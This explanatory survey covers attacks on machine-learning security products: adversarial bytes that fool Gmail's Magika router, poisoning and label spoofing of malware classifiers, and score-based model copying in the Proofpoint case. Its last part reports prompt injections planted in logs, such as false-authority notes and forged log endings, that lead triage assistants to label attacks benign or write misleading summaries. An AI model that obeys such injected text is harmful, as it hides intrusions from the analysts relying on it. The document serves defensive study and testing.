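A scanner can only find malware in the files it receives, so when a product has several specialised scanners, an attacker may find it easier to attack the step that chooses between them. Gmail uses Magika, the file-type model, for this step. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker could mislead Magika, got a malicious file through Gmail, and then helped Gmail's engineers fix the weakness. They give the most detailed public account of an attack that starts with one model and ends in a working product. It is also a vendor's account of its own product, since the ten researchers did the work at Google and Google DeepMind, and seven had helped create Magika.

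### How a wrong label hides a file

When an attachment matches no signature, Magika and some older file-type classifiers determine which specialised scanners receive it. A PDF scanner might look for scripts, while a scanner for Windows programs might check which functions the program imports. A PDF imports no functions, so if a malicious PDF goes to the Windows scanner, that scanner can work correctly and still find nothing.

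Fooling Magika is easier for an attacker than fooling the PDF scanner. The scanner is built to recognise malicious behaviour, so hiding that behaviour could mean rewriting the malware. Magika only identifies the file's type, so the attacker can leave the malicious part alone and change bytes elsewhere.

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker writes the malware without considering detection, then disguises the finished file. They acknowledge that malware designed from the start to evade the detector might do so more easily, but they consider their assumption more realistic because writing malware and constructing adversarial examples take different skills.

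Routing was a weak point even without machine learning. *Where the Polyglots Are* (Koch, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) studies polyglots, which are files valid in two or more formats. A product that recognises only one of the formats may never run the scanner for the other. The paper cites a 2012 study in which such files evaded 20 of 36 malware detectors, and a later one in which four commercial products missed all 199 malicious files that combined an image with a Java program. Koch and colleagues suspect that misrouting caused the second result but can't prove it. They also found 15 real attacks that used polyglots, including some by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The paper recommends either holding polyglots back or sending them to the scanner for each format they contain.

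### An accurate model that became critical

Magika improved Gmail's routing of ordinary files. By Google's own figures, published by Fratantonio and colleagues with the model in February 2024, it sent 11% more files to specialised document scanners than the earlier handwritten rules had, and reduced the share of unidentified files to 3%. The later paper estimates that several million files a day reach Microsoft Office document scanners only because of Magika.

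When Magika isn't confident enough about a file's type, it returns a generic label, such as "unknown binary data". If a product skips its specialised scanners for these files, an attacker can avoid those scanners by lowering the model's confidence, without having to imitate another file type.

Magika's F1 score of 99% is weak evidence of how well it identifies the file types of malware, where Gmail most needs to avoid mistakes. Nobody had altered the test files to deceive the model, and its developers had left out flagged files because malicious files are more likely to disguise their type.

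Magika's creators did not claim that it could withstand attacks. In their paper, Fratantonio and colleagues warn that attackers could use the open model to find small changes that produce a wrong label, and that making it resilient would take significant work. Nasr and colleagues report that Magika's creators also said they were "looking forward to seeing adversarial examples from the community". The 2024 announcement gave a more optimistic impression, because it listed attackers' constant attempts to confuse file-type detection among the reasons for building Magika.

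Gmail added Magika alongside its existing classifiers because Magika was more accurate for many important file types. For those types, the security of the whole scanner then depended partly on a model whose creators had never claimed it was secure. Testing Magika alone could have shown that it was easy to fool, but not what an attacker could do once it mislabeled a file.

### The white-box and black-box attackers

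The study's white-box attacker has the exact weights (parameters) of the production model. This is normally a strong assumption, since a vendor can keep a model on its own servers, but Google had published Magika's weights and Gmail was running the same ones. The researchers first suspected this, then confirmed it by sending samples through Gmail and comparing its behaviour with the public model's, a test anyone with a Gmail account could have tried.

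"White-box" here describes only the attacker's knowledge of Magika. The researchers had to infer some of Gmail's other rules, such as how a file's name affects the choice of scanner, from Gmail's behaviour.

The black-box attacker knows Magika's design and training method and can collect similar training data, but doesn't know the production weights or a small set of secrets, such as an encryption key. They can adjust files based on the real product's responses (a query attack) or develop the changes on substitute models (a transfer attack). The study's defences are aimed at transfer attacks.

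### What the researchers measured

The headline figures come from separate experiments with different targets.

| Target | Files | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magika alone | 1,130 files of 113 types | A wrong label, even if the altered file no longer opened | 90% with 5 changed bytes |
| Magika alone | Seven common formats | A wrong label on a file that was still valid | 90% with 13 changed bytes |
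| Gmail's complete scanner | One malicious PDF | Delivery to another account | Delivered |
| Magika with the new defence | The same 1,130 files | A wrong label, by an attacker without the weights or key | 20% with 50 changed bytes |

The researchers chose the bytes by adapting a gradient-based attack on language models. The original attack searches for text that changes a chatbot's response when added to a prompt. The adapted version searches for bytes in a file that strongly affect Magika's decision, tries different values, keeps the most effective change, and repeats.

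In the first experiment, changing fewer than three bytes was enough for more than half the files. But many of these changes could have left a file that no program would open, so the result shows a weakness in the model rather than a usable attack.

The second experiment allowed only changes that kept the file valid, meaning that the operating system still recognised it and its internal structure remained intact. The researchers changed only parts that don't affect what the file does, such as comments. They tested PDFs, ZIP archives, Word and Excel documents, Linux programs, PNG images and JavaScript. Office documents needed the most changes, but with no limit on the number of bytes, the attack succeeded on every file.

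These changes were small partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. Thirteen bytes are a tiny fraction of a large document but nearly 1% of that input. The rest of the document doesn't affect the label, so an attacker can ignore it.

The researchers describe these results as attacks on malware, but the 1,130 files came from Magika's own test set, which excluded flagged files. They used the same set throughout, so each of the seven formats would have had about ten files. Magika doesn't classify files as harmful or harmless, so malware would probably give similar results. However, the researchers checked whether malicious behaviour survived only in the files from their Gmail demonstration, and did not check every format.

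### One PDF through Gmail

To test the complete scanner, the researchers picked a malicious PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus products had failed to detect, so signatures were unlikely to stop it. They altered the file to mislead both Magika and conventional file-type tools, and removed its ".pdf" extension. Gmail delivered it to a second account that they controlled, and it opened normally in the PDF viewer on an Ubuntu Linux computer.

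The file's name mattered because Gmail also has simple rules about file extensions that don't use machine learning. It refused files ending in ".exe" at upload, and it appeared to send any file ending in ".pdf" to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's label. These rules made the attack less practical because a file without an extension may not open on the victim's computer, and the attacker might have to persuade the victim to rename it.

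Philippe Lagadec, who works on malware detection, recommends checking file names and contents together for a similar reason. He points out in *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats* (2025) that operating systems generally use the extension to decide which program opens a file. A sender who chooses a false extension therefore also changes what happens when the victim opens the file.

The Gmail test shows that a malicious file could get through, but it used only one file, so it doesn't give a success rate. The 90% in the study's abstract is the share of files that Magika mislabelled. It is easy to misread as the share that got through Gmail, because the abstract mentions both results in the same sentence.

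Nasr and colleagues also don't report what happened when they sent the same PDF without its extension but with its bytes unchanged, so the test doesn't show how much the misrouting contributed. Since popular antivirus products had already missed this PDF, Gmail's own PDF scanner might have missed it too. The researchers' explanation fits the pipeline's design, but a stronger test would have sent several PDFs that Gmail's scanner was known to detect, each with and without the changes.

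### Permissions and disclosure

The researchers got permission from the Gmail team before testing the live service, and they sent malware only to their own accounts. They worked with the team on a fix, which Gmail deployed before the study was published. They released the defence code but withheld the attack code, which universities can request.

Unlike Skylight, Google's researchers worked for the company whose product they attacked, so they could arrange permission and a fix internally. Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works against the deployed system. Their evidence comes from inside Google, and outsiders can't check it because the model is private.

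### Searching for a defence

The simplest response was to leave the public model available and run a different one in Gmail. The researchers tried several ways of making the private model different enough.

| Defence | Benefit | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the same design from a different random start | With one substitute model, a 10-byte attack worked only 35% of the time | With more substitutes, the attack became nearly as effective as one using the real weights |
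| Change the neural network's design | The attacker had to change more bytes | Substitutes with varied designs made the attack more effective |
| Read different parts of each file | Far fewer attacks transferred from a single substitute | With up to 4,096 substitutes, the success rate rose above 90% |
| Train on altered files | The model resisted small changes | It failed against larger changes and became less accurate on ordinary files |
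| Make the two models respond to different changes | Attacks transferred less well from the public model | Substitutes trained in the same way overcame much of the protection |

Adversarial training, which means training the model on altered files, was the defence with the clearest drawback, and the researchers abandoned it. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered changes of up to 15. Google's systems use Magika on hundreds of billions of files a week. If the test accuracy applied to that traffic, a two-point drop would add about two billion wrong labels for every 100 billion files.

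The last method in the table, called similarity unpairing, starts with the private model and adjusts a copy for public release. The training minimises

*L* = *E* + λ*C*

where *E* is the copy's classification error, *C* measures how similar the two models' gradients are, and λ sets how much weight the similarity gets. The public model should remain accurate but give an attacker misleading information about which bytes affect the private one. It worked less well once attackers used the same method to train more models.

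Gmail adopted a defence that scrambles the file's bytes before the private model reads them. It divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method, to each block with a secret key. Google trains the private model to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker can still find changes that fool the public model, but without the key they can't tell how the scrambling will alter those changes.

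AES normally uses at least ten rounds. The researchers found that extra rounds reduced the model's accuracy considerably, because each round hides more of the patterns that distinguish file types. One round would be poor encryption, but it preserves enough of these patterns for classification and still disrupts transfer attacks. The researchers describe the loss of accuracy from one round as small, though they show it only in a chart and don't give a number. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

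To test the defence, they gave the attacker 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key, so the attacker knew the method but not Gmail's key. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of these successes may not have come from transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes the defended model to make mistakes.

The improvement from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 combines the effects of keeping the model private and scrambling with a secret key, since the first attacker had Gmail's weights and the second did not. The defences in the table give a better idea of what the scrambling added, because attackers with enough substitutes could defeat other private models.

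### No longer the weakest link?

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of the scanner, and they don't claim to have solved adversarial examples. Their goal is sensible for a product, because an attacker who can fool the PDF scanner more easily has little reason to attack Magika.

It is harder to say whether they achieved it, because the study counts changed bytes, which is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. The researchers also did not measure how hard it would be to fool the specialised scanners directly, so the study does not show which component is now weakest.

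Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train the original Magika on a machine with one graphics card. At that rate, training 512 substitute models would take about 3,500 days on the same machine, or about a week on 512 such machines. An attacker could probably save much of this time, because Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the training data. The attack might be too expensive for an ordinary phishing campaign but affordable for a government.

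Other attacks may be easier. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could still defeat the defence with enough queries. The attacker could send test files to their own Gmail account, although Google would receive a copy of each one. Without using gradients, Lagadec made the public version of Magika mislabel more than 1,000 malicious scripts with one simple change. He did not test Gmail, so his result doesn't show how its complete scanner would respond.

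### Releasing a production model

Google gave attackers a copy to practise on in private when it published the weights that Gmail used. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that open release also lets security researchers study real systems and develop better defences. Their own study is weak support for that argument, because Google's employees could have tested the model without making it public. Lagadec's work is a better example, because he found a weakness in the public model as an outsider and announced that he would publish an add-on to reduce it.

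Nasr and colleagues' compromise is to release one model and run another with a secret key. They conclude that the public model then gives an attacker no advantage against the private one. They tested a limited set of attacks, so this conclusion is somewhat stronger than their evidence, but the public model clearly becomes much less useful to an attacker.

The compromise doesn't protect other organisations that use the public model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) appeared a month after the study and reported more than a million downloads a month. It covered the new version's speed, accuracy and support for over 200 file types, but not its resistance to attack. A company that uses this version to choose which malware scanner checks each file is in much the same position as Gmail before the repair, because attackers can download the model. The company could use the published defence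 code to train a private version with its own key, but it would need its own training data because Google's is proprietary.

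## Retraining, feedback and exposed scores

Testing a frozen model misses two ways attackers interact with a security product. Vendors keep retraining their models on new files, some of which come from attackers. Attackers can also collect the product's scores, verdicts and explanations and use them to build a copy of the model.

### How a planted file reaches a model

A malware classifier needs a steady supply of new, labeled files. These files and labels can come from public scanning services, other vendors' verdicts, analysts' decisions, and telemetry, the reports that a product sends its vendor from customers' computers. An outsider can influence all of these sources. For example, anyone who buys the product becomes a source of telemetry.

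*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues) explains how VirusTotal became a common source of labels. Security companies and researchers collect files from it and usually count a file as malicious once enough antivirus engines have flagged it. If the engines are wrong, models trained on those labels learn the mistake. The same can happen inside a single company. If a triage assistant wrongly closes an alert and the vendor treats closed alerts as examples of harmless activity, the error becomes training data for the next version.

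The table follows a planted file through a typical pipeline. Vendors publish little about their own pipelines, so the checks are general ones.

| Stage | What can go wrong | A check that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | An attacker submits many variants of one file | Limit how much any one source contributes, and group near-identical files |
| Labelling | Engines or analysts give the file the wrong label | Run the file, and find out why each engine flagged it |
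| Training | The model learns from the wrong label | Look for files that differ sharply from others with the same label |
| Release | The new model replaces the old one everywhere | Test it on altered files and popular harmless programs, release it gradually, and keep the old version |

One public incident reached at least the second stage. According to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), someone took a sample from a common ransomware family, used a program that rewrites executable code to make "mutant" versions, and uploaded them. Several vendors then labelled the mutants as that ransomware, although most of the mutants wouldn't run. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, names VirusTotal as the platform and credits McAfee's researchers with the discovery. All the samples had the same compile time, and a check at collection could look for clues like this.

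MITRE classes the incident as poisoning of the vendors' training data. But neither account reports a measured change in any vendor's model, and flagging a broken copy of ransomware is a minor false alarm at most. The incident is stronger evidence that doubtful labels can spread between vendors than that they damage detection.

### Harmless apps with malicious labels

Lan and colleagues tested the whole route on Android apps, though with research classifiers instead of a vendor's own. They put a small piece of known malware into harmless apps, in a place where it did not affect how they ran. On average, 20 antivirus engines flagged each altered app. The addition did not change the features computed for three well-known research detectors, including DREBIN. Training data built from these apps would therefore pair a harmless app's features with the label "malicious".

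The researchers call this label spoofing. The attacker does not edit the labels, and the engines correctly detect that the app contains something known to be malicious. But all 20 detections came from recognising the same inserted file, mostly by its hash, so a vendor that counts them as independent evidence overestimates how strong the evidence is.

In an emulated training pipeline with 40,000 apps, poisoning 1% of the training data reduced the detectors' performance by 15% at low false-alarm rates. In a second attack, the researchers made altered clones of one harmless app to get that app flagged. Poisoning 0.015% of the training data, or six apps in a set of 40,000, was enough, and the detectors' overall accuracy held up. The target app itself was unaltered, so its developer would have had nothing to fix.

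The spoofed apps were hard to remove. Defences designed for similar kinds of poisoning made the detectors worse, by more than Lan and colleagues think a working product could accept. The results apply to downstream models for which the antivirus engines' verdicts are used as correct labels, because Lan and colleagues don't assume that vendors retrain their main engines on VirusTotal's data.

### Adversarial benign files

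The harmless programs that Kozák and Jureček altered to look malicious are adversarial benign files. The classifier's output *f*(*x*) is 0 for files it classifies as harmless and 1 for files it classifies as malicious. The attacker starts with a harmless file for which *f*(*x*) = 0 and looks for a change δ such that *f*(*x* + δ) = 1. Evasion starts with malware and looks for a change that turns the output from 1 to 0, so Kozák and Jureček could reuse existing malware generators by reversing their goal. Between 16% and 98% of the altered files fooled the target classifier, depending on the generator.

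An attacker can use such files to cause false alarms, perhaps hoping that the vendor will respond by making the detector more lenient. But flagging an altered copy of a program doesn't block the original. To get the original blocked, an attacker has to change the model, as Lan and colleagues did with their clones.

Kozák and Jureček also used altered files to poison a classifier of the same type as EMBER's. They replaced some of the ordinary files in its training set with altered ones, which apparently kept their correct labels, and measured detection on EMBER's 200,000 test files. The main experiment used 30,000 training files and combined the output of several generators. At a contamination rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier detected:

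- 83.88% of malware when the altered files were harmless programs
- 86.07% when they were malware
- 86.43% when they were a mixture

The paper concludes that altered harmless files do more damage than altered malware. The difference is small but consistent, at 2.19 percentage points for this threshold and between 0.96 and 1.40 for the other four tested. The unpoisoned result appears only in a chart, so these figures don't give the total loss. A contamination rate of 10% appears to mean 1,500 files, or 5% of the training set, because at 100% altered files replaced one of the two classes, which is half the set.

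In a smaller experiment that used one generator at a time, the results varied by generator and neither kind of file was clearly worse. That classifier had only 2,000 training files and detected 62.44% of malware before any poisoning. At 10% contamination, four of the 16 poisoned versions did slightly better than the clean one, so noise probably explains much of the variation.

### Half a percent of the training data

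Košťál and Jureček found a much larger effect when the labels were wrong. Their poisoning experiment, part of the May 2026 dataset of altered malware, imitates a vendor that collects new files and labels them with an existing classifier. Some of the altered malware fools that classifier and enters the training set labeled as harmless. The researchers use τ for the share of altered files mislabeled this way, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

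They trained 99 classifiers on each half of the dataset, with altered files making up between 0.1% and 20% of the training data and τ ranging from 0 to 1. They then measured how many other altered malware files each classifier passed as harmless. In the half sorted by family, the clean classifier passed 26.1%. When mislabelled files made up 0.5% of the training data, the figure rose to 92.8%.

The usual accuracy test did not reveal the damage. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 both before and after the poisoning, so a vendor that checked only this score before release would have shipped the poisoned model.

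Correct labels had the opposite effect. In the same half of the dataset, adding altered files generally reduced evasion when no more than 10% of them were mislabelled, but evasion rose when 20% or more were, however many were added. In the half sorted by type, the classifier could tolerate a somewhat higher share of wrong labels. A vendor that trains on altered malware to strengthen its product therefore needs to know how often its labelling process mislabels altered malware, because the error rate across all files could be low even if the rate for altered malware is high.

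The jump to 92.8% probably overstates the danger to a commercial product. The planted files and the test files came from the same generators, so the classifier may have learned to treat traces of those generators as a sign of a harmless file. That would still help an attacker who kept using the same generator, but the result is weaker evidence about other malware. The family classifier was also badly overfitted and detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other half of the dataset. The type classifier was more realistic, but it passed 72.9% of altered files before any poisoning, so poisoning had less room to raise that rate.

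This result is compatible with Kozák and Jureček's finding that altered files reduced detection even with apparently correct labels. They tested detection of ordinary malware, while the 2026 experiment tested detection of altered malware. A retrained model can get better at detecting one and worse at detecting the other, so a vendor has to measure both.

### The Proofpoint case

An attacker who can't influence a model's training may still be able to copy the model. In 2019, researchers found that Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial email filter, wrote its model's scores into the headers of the messages it processed. According to MITRE's account of the case, the researchers sent many emails through the filter, collected the scores, and trained a small neural network to predict them from the words in each message. They studied this copy to learn which words raised or lowered the score,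 then wrote malicious emails that scored well on the real system.

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the US government's entry for the flaw, confirms the outline of the attack. It was published on 30 March 2020 and covers versions up to 8 September 2019. It describes how an attacker could copy the model and write emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails".

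Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that every version of the product was affected but disputes how much the flaw mattered. The company says that the score was an intermediate result from a spam engine, that the product did not use the score directly to block spam, and that it did not use that engine to detect malware. Proofpoint also says that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers also had a newer engine, which adjusted its scoring for each recipient.

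The response also explains how an outsider could see the scores. When someone emailed a nonexistent address, the filter could score the message and pass it to the customer's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the score still in the headers. Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail to invalid addresses at the filter, and said they could also remove the score header without making the product less effective.

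MITRE concludes that the emails bypassed the protection system. But neither its account nor the other records say how many messages reached an inbox, so the published evidence shows that the emails got better scores but not whether they were delivered. Proofpoint's argument about its other engines is plausible, but the company published no test of them against the researchers' emails.

MITRE's underlying vulnerability record, *CVE-2019-20634*, rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low", as does Proofpoint. The rating counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked scores but not the harm an attacker could do with them, such as getting a phishing email delivered. A red team that ranked its findings by such ratings could easily put an exposed score near the bottom of the list.

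### What it takes to copy a model

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on copying image classifiers. It describes attackers by what they know about the model, what the model returns, and how many queries they can make. The Proofpoint case fits this description reasonably well.

| What the attacker needs | Range in the image studies | Proofpoint case |
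|---|---|---|
| Inputs to submit | From the model's original type of data to artificial images | Emails, which are easy to obtain |
| Outputs | Labels, scores or explanations | A score, generally from 1 to 999 |
| A design for the copy | The same as the target's or different | A simple neural network |
| Queries | From under 10,000 to over a million | "Many"; no number given |

An attacker usually learns more from a score than from a label. If a filter only reports "delivered", the attacker can't tell whether a new word made the message look slightly safer. Attackers can still copy a model when its scores are hidden. In another case in MITRE's catalogue, researchers ran malicious and clean files through Kaspersky's antivirus product, recorded its verdicts, and trained a copy on them. Most of the files they altered to fool the copy also evaded the product's model. They had also learned which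 features the model used, because the product computed them on the user's computer before sending them to the cloud.

Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish three measures of a copy's quality. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. Transferability is how often an input designed to fool the copy also fools the original.

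For a security product, high fidelity can be misleading. If a filter holds 10 of every 1,000 emails, a "copy" that delivers everything agrees with it 99% of the time but is useless. An attacker who wants to get mail delivered needs transferability, which is the hardest of the three to compare between studies because researchers craft test inputs differently and allow changes of different sizes.

The review contains little about copying a model from its explanations. None of the 47 papers combined explanations with real images from outside the original type of data. The explanations they studied were mostly maps of the parts of an image that influenced the model, which are quite different from a triage assistant's written reasons. It isn't known how much those reasons would help someone copy the model.

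### Testing without contaminating shared data

Testing a live product for poisoning could cause the harm the testers are looking for. VirusTotal stores every file it receives, and others may later train models on them. Even research that only measures detection can add to the problem. When Košťál and Jureček needed VirusTotal's verdict on a file with no recent report, their software uploaded the file. Someone who later collects these samples and trusts the engines' verdicts could recreate the mislabelling that the experiment simulated.

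A vendor's red team can avoid this by copying the training pipeline into an isolated environment. The testers add a known number of marked files where outside files normally enter. They record how many survive each check, what labels they receive, and whether they reach the training set. They then train one model with the marked files and one without, and compare the two on ordinary malware, altered malware and widely used harmless programs, since the damage may not show up in a single accuracy score. Training several pairs with different random starts would help separate a real effect from noise. Afterwards, the team deletes the models and the marked files.

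The team should test the labelling stage separately. It can give analysts a mixture of ordinary and planted files and count their mistakes, or replay stored verdicts from other vendors without submitting anything new. If customers can report false alarms, the team can also send coordinated false reports from test accounts in the isolated copy and check whether they change a label.

Customers usually can't inspect the vendor's training pipeline. They can turn off automatic sample submission on test machines, if the product allows it, and keep altered files off public scanners. If the product has to contact the vendor's cloud, customers should give the vendor the hash of every test file so it can exclude those files. They can also ask whether one customer's reports can affect everyone else's model, and how quickly the vendor can withdraw a bad update.

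Testing for model copying doesn't require poisoned data, but the queries may enter the vendor's telemetry, so it is still safer to test on a replica. The testers first list everything an outsider or subscriber can see, including headers on returned mail and detailed logs like the one that showed Cylance's scores to Skylight. They then use a fixed number of queries to build one copy from the scores and another from the verdicts alone, and measure how many of the inputs that fool each copy also fool the product. Repeating the measurement after a few days of normal updates would test a defence like Proofpoint's, which depends on the model changing faster than an attacker can copy it.

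## Language models that triage logs and alerts

An attacker who can't influence a model's training can still influence what the model reads. This takes very little effort if the model triages logs, because logs record what attackers do. When someone sends a web server a request meant to break into its database, the server normally logs the request even if the attempt fails. The log entry may include the requested URL, the browser name sent with the request and any submitted text. A triage assistant that reviews the entry reads all of this as evidence.

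In most indirect prompt injections, the attacker plants text in a web page or document but can't be sure that an assistant will open it. Logging removes much of this uncertainty, because even a firewall that blocks a request may log its text. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single request can carry both the intrusion attempt and an instruction to ignore it. The product can't simply delete everything the attacker wrote, since those words are often the best evidence of an attack.

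### Four attacks on a triage assistant

Pandey and Bhujang tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. They assumed an attacker who could send traffic to a company's public servers and knew that a language model would read the logs, but who had no password and didn't know the model's instructions. The model's task was to label a log entry, summarise it or recommend a response. It had no tools, so an attack could only change what the analyst read.

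The researchers generated the logs from templates for six kinds of attack, such as SQL injection, in which someone submits database commands through a web form. Each test used 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones. The researchers added an injected instruction to one attacker-written field of every malicious entry, using four classes of attack:

- A direct override tells the model to disregard its instructions.
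- A false claim of authority poses as a note from someone on the security team.
- Fake structure imitates the marker at the end of a log entry and adds a forged conclusion, as if the attacker's text had stopped and the system's had begun.
- An obfuscated instruction looks like encoded data.

They tried each class with no defence and with three simple ones. Structured prompting labels every field and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. Sanitising adds a filter that removes phrases typical of injections. Constrained output uses structured prompting without the filter, and limits the answer to fixed labels or prewritten sentences.

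An injection succeeded if the model labeled a malicious entry "benign" or recommended doing nothing about it. For summaries, it succeeded if the summary followed the injected instruction, left out the attack, or reached a reassuring conclusion that the log contradicted. The table gives the success rates for the two classes that worked best.

| Attack and task | No defence | Structured prompting | Sanitising | Constrained output |
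|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, recommendation | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Fake structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Fake structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Fake structure, recommendation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Direct overrides never got a malicious entry labelled benign, but they affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Obfuscated instructions never worked, but they were just ordinary text with a prefix that looks like encoding, so this result doesn't show whether instructions that are actually encoded would work.

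The entries with direct overrides serve as a rough control, because they described the same kinds of attack as the false-authority entries and the model never labelled one benign. The model could evidently recognise these attacks, so the 68% for false authority reflects the injected claim rather than poor detection.

Averaged over all classes and tasks, the success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 17.3% with structured prompting, 13.2% with sanitising and 11.8% with constrained output. But half of the attacks in each average rarely or never work, and a competent attacker would soon stop using them. For false authority and fake structure alone, the average fell from about 50% to about 23%. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for the 80 harmless entries, so it is unclear whether the defences made the assistant more likely to flag ordinary traffic.

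### Why a restricted answer can do worse

Constrained output had the best average, but for labels it did worse against false authority than structured prompting alone. The attack succeeded on about 40 of the 120 entries with constrained output and 18 with structured prompting alone, a difference too large to be explained by the study's margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the restriction comes too late, because the model has already processed the false claim when it chooses a label, and that a choice between only two answers tips more decisions towards "benign". This doesn't quite fit their method, which allowed three labels, including "suspicious". The model also processed the false claim under structured prompting, where the attack was less effective. Another possible reason is that the study applied the restriction after the model had answered,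 so a vague answer that would not have counted as benign in free text had to be given one of the labels. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Nakajima's experiment in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (2026), presented at the Black Hat Asia conference, had much better results with a fixed format. It tested an agent that uses the forensic tool Velociraptor to investigate computers after a break-in. The attacker already controlled a Windows computer and hid an instruction in the settings of a scheduled task, which the agent then read. The attack succeeded if the agent reported no threat. Nakajima ran the attack 50 times for each combination of four models and four versions of the analyst's request.

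| Analyst's request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields required | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
| Casual request | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

The most formal request required an answer in fixed fields, including lists of reasons and notable tasks. Nakajima attributes the low success rates to the format and the fixed objectives. This request also told the agent step by step what to look for, which may also have contributed.

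The attacks also differed. Nakajima injected text to make the model write a set sentence, which had no obvious place in the required fields, while the attacker in the Watchtower study wanted a label that the product already allowed. A fixed format probably helps most against an attacker who wants an answer that doesn't fit it. An attacker who had seen the format could ask for a permitted answer, and a red team should try this before anyone relies on the format as a defence.

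### Summaries that mislead without a false verdict

A monitoring tool that checks for malicious entries labelled "benign" would miss most of the misleading summaries in the Watchtower study. When the attack used fake structure and no defence was in place, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. The study counted no explicit benign labels among them. That count may be too low, though an error there wouldn't affect the 96% figure. The study's printed example of a successful attack describes the traffic as benign, but its results list no such label for this attack under any defence.

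Summaries are more exposed than labels because they involve more than picking one of a few options. The model has to select which facts to include and how certain to sound, and each of these choices can mislead an analyst who doesn't open the original log.

A summary can report an attack and still send the analyst to the wrong place. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes how a consultant at the security company got models to alter the details of an attack, hide it or invent events as a distraction. In one case, which LevelBlue detailed later, the consultant made a failed attempt to sign in to a Windows computer, with instructions in place of the user name and domain. The model's summary correctly reported a failed sign-in, but it named an unrelated payroll computer as the source, gave a false network address and advised the analyst to investigate that address.

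This was a single demonstration with a general-purpose model and a two-sentence prompt, so it doesn't give a success rate for any product, but it shows why the length of log fields matters. The consultant found documentation online that gave a 20-character limit for the user name, but Windows logged 120 characters in each of the two fields. Microsoft decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

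Google treated a similar finding in one of its own products as a flaw. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how an outsider could send a web request that left an instruction in a customer's logs. When the customer asked Google's assistant about those logs, its answer could include a phishing link. The user had to open an extra panel to see the instruction. Tenable, which sells security products, reported the flaw in December 2024. Google paid a bounty and said in March 2025 that it had fixed the problem.

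The fix stopped the assistant from making links in log summaries clickable. It changed the product around the model, so it works even if the model follows the injected instruction. It does not prevent summaries that omit an attack or name the wrong computer. To find those failures, testers have to compare the facts in each summary, such as machines, accounts and addresses, with the original record.

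### Does the injected text reach the model?

Pandey and Bhujang gave the model every malicious entry directly. A product that searches a large store of logs may never pass the entry containing the injection to the model, so when an attack fails, testers have to determine whether the model resisted it or never received it.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured this difference in 2,250 tests of an assistant that retrieves the log excerpts most relevant to the analyst's question and then summarises them. The injected text was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as a contact for the incident. It succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall, but in 60.4% when the store held only ten entries, one of them poisoned.

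When one log entry in 100 was poisoned, the attack failed every time because the search never retrieved that entry, so these failures are not evidence that the model can resist the attack. The attack also failed with one poisoned entry in 50, although the search retrieved that entry every time. Relying on a large number of logs for protection would be risky because an analyst who narrows a search to a few suspicious events creates the conditions in which the attack worked best.

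This small project self-published its results without peer review. It tested five small open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, using a prompt that did not warn them that logs were untrusted. Average attack success rates ranged from 2.4% to 26.4% across the models. The project cautions that a model with a low rate may just be bad at following instructions in general, including the analyst's.

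Real logging systems also shorten, rewrite and discard text before a model reads it. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster from Salesforce at the DEF CON 34 conference in August 2026, reports testing which attacker-written fields survive in a production SIEM and which of those can steer the agents that read them. This test fills a gap in the Watchtower study, but the poster's abstract gives no figures.

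### A simulated analyst and a real model

Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst, a program that uses no language model and returns the same answers every time. They took its success rates from earlier research and compared it with gpt-4o-mini on all 48 combinations of attack, defence and task.

The simulator predicted that, without defences, direct overrides would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign, but the real figure was zero. For fake structure in undefended summaries, it predicted 95% and the real figure was 96%, but it underestimated how well that attack worked against the defences. Its predictions missed the real rates by an average of 30 percentage points for labels, 27 for summaries and 22 for recommendations. The correlations between predicted and real rates were 0.22, 0.42 and 0.47, respectively.

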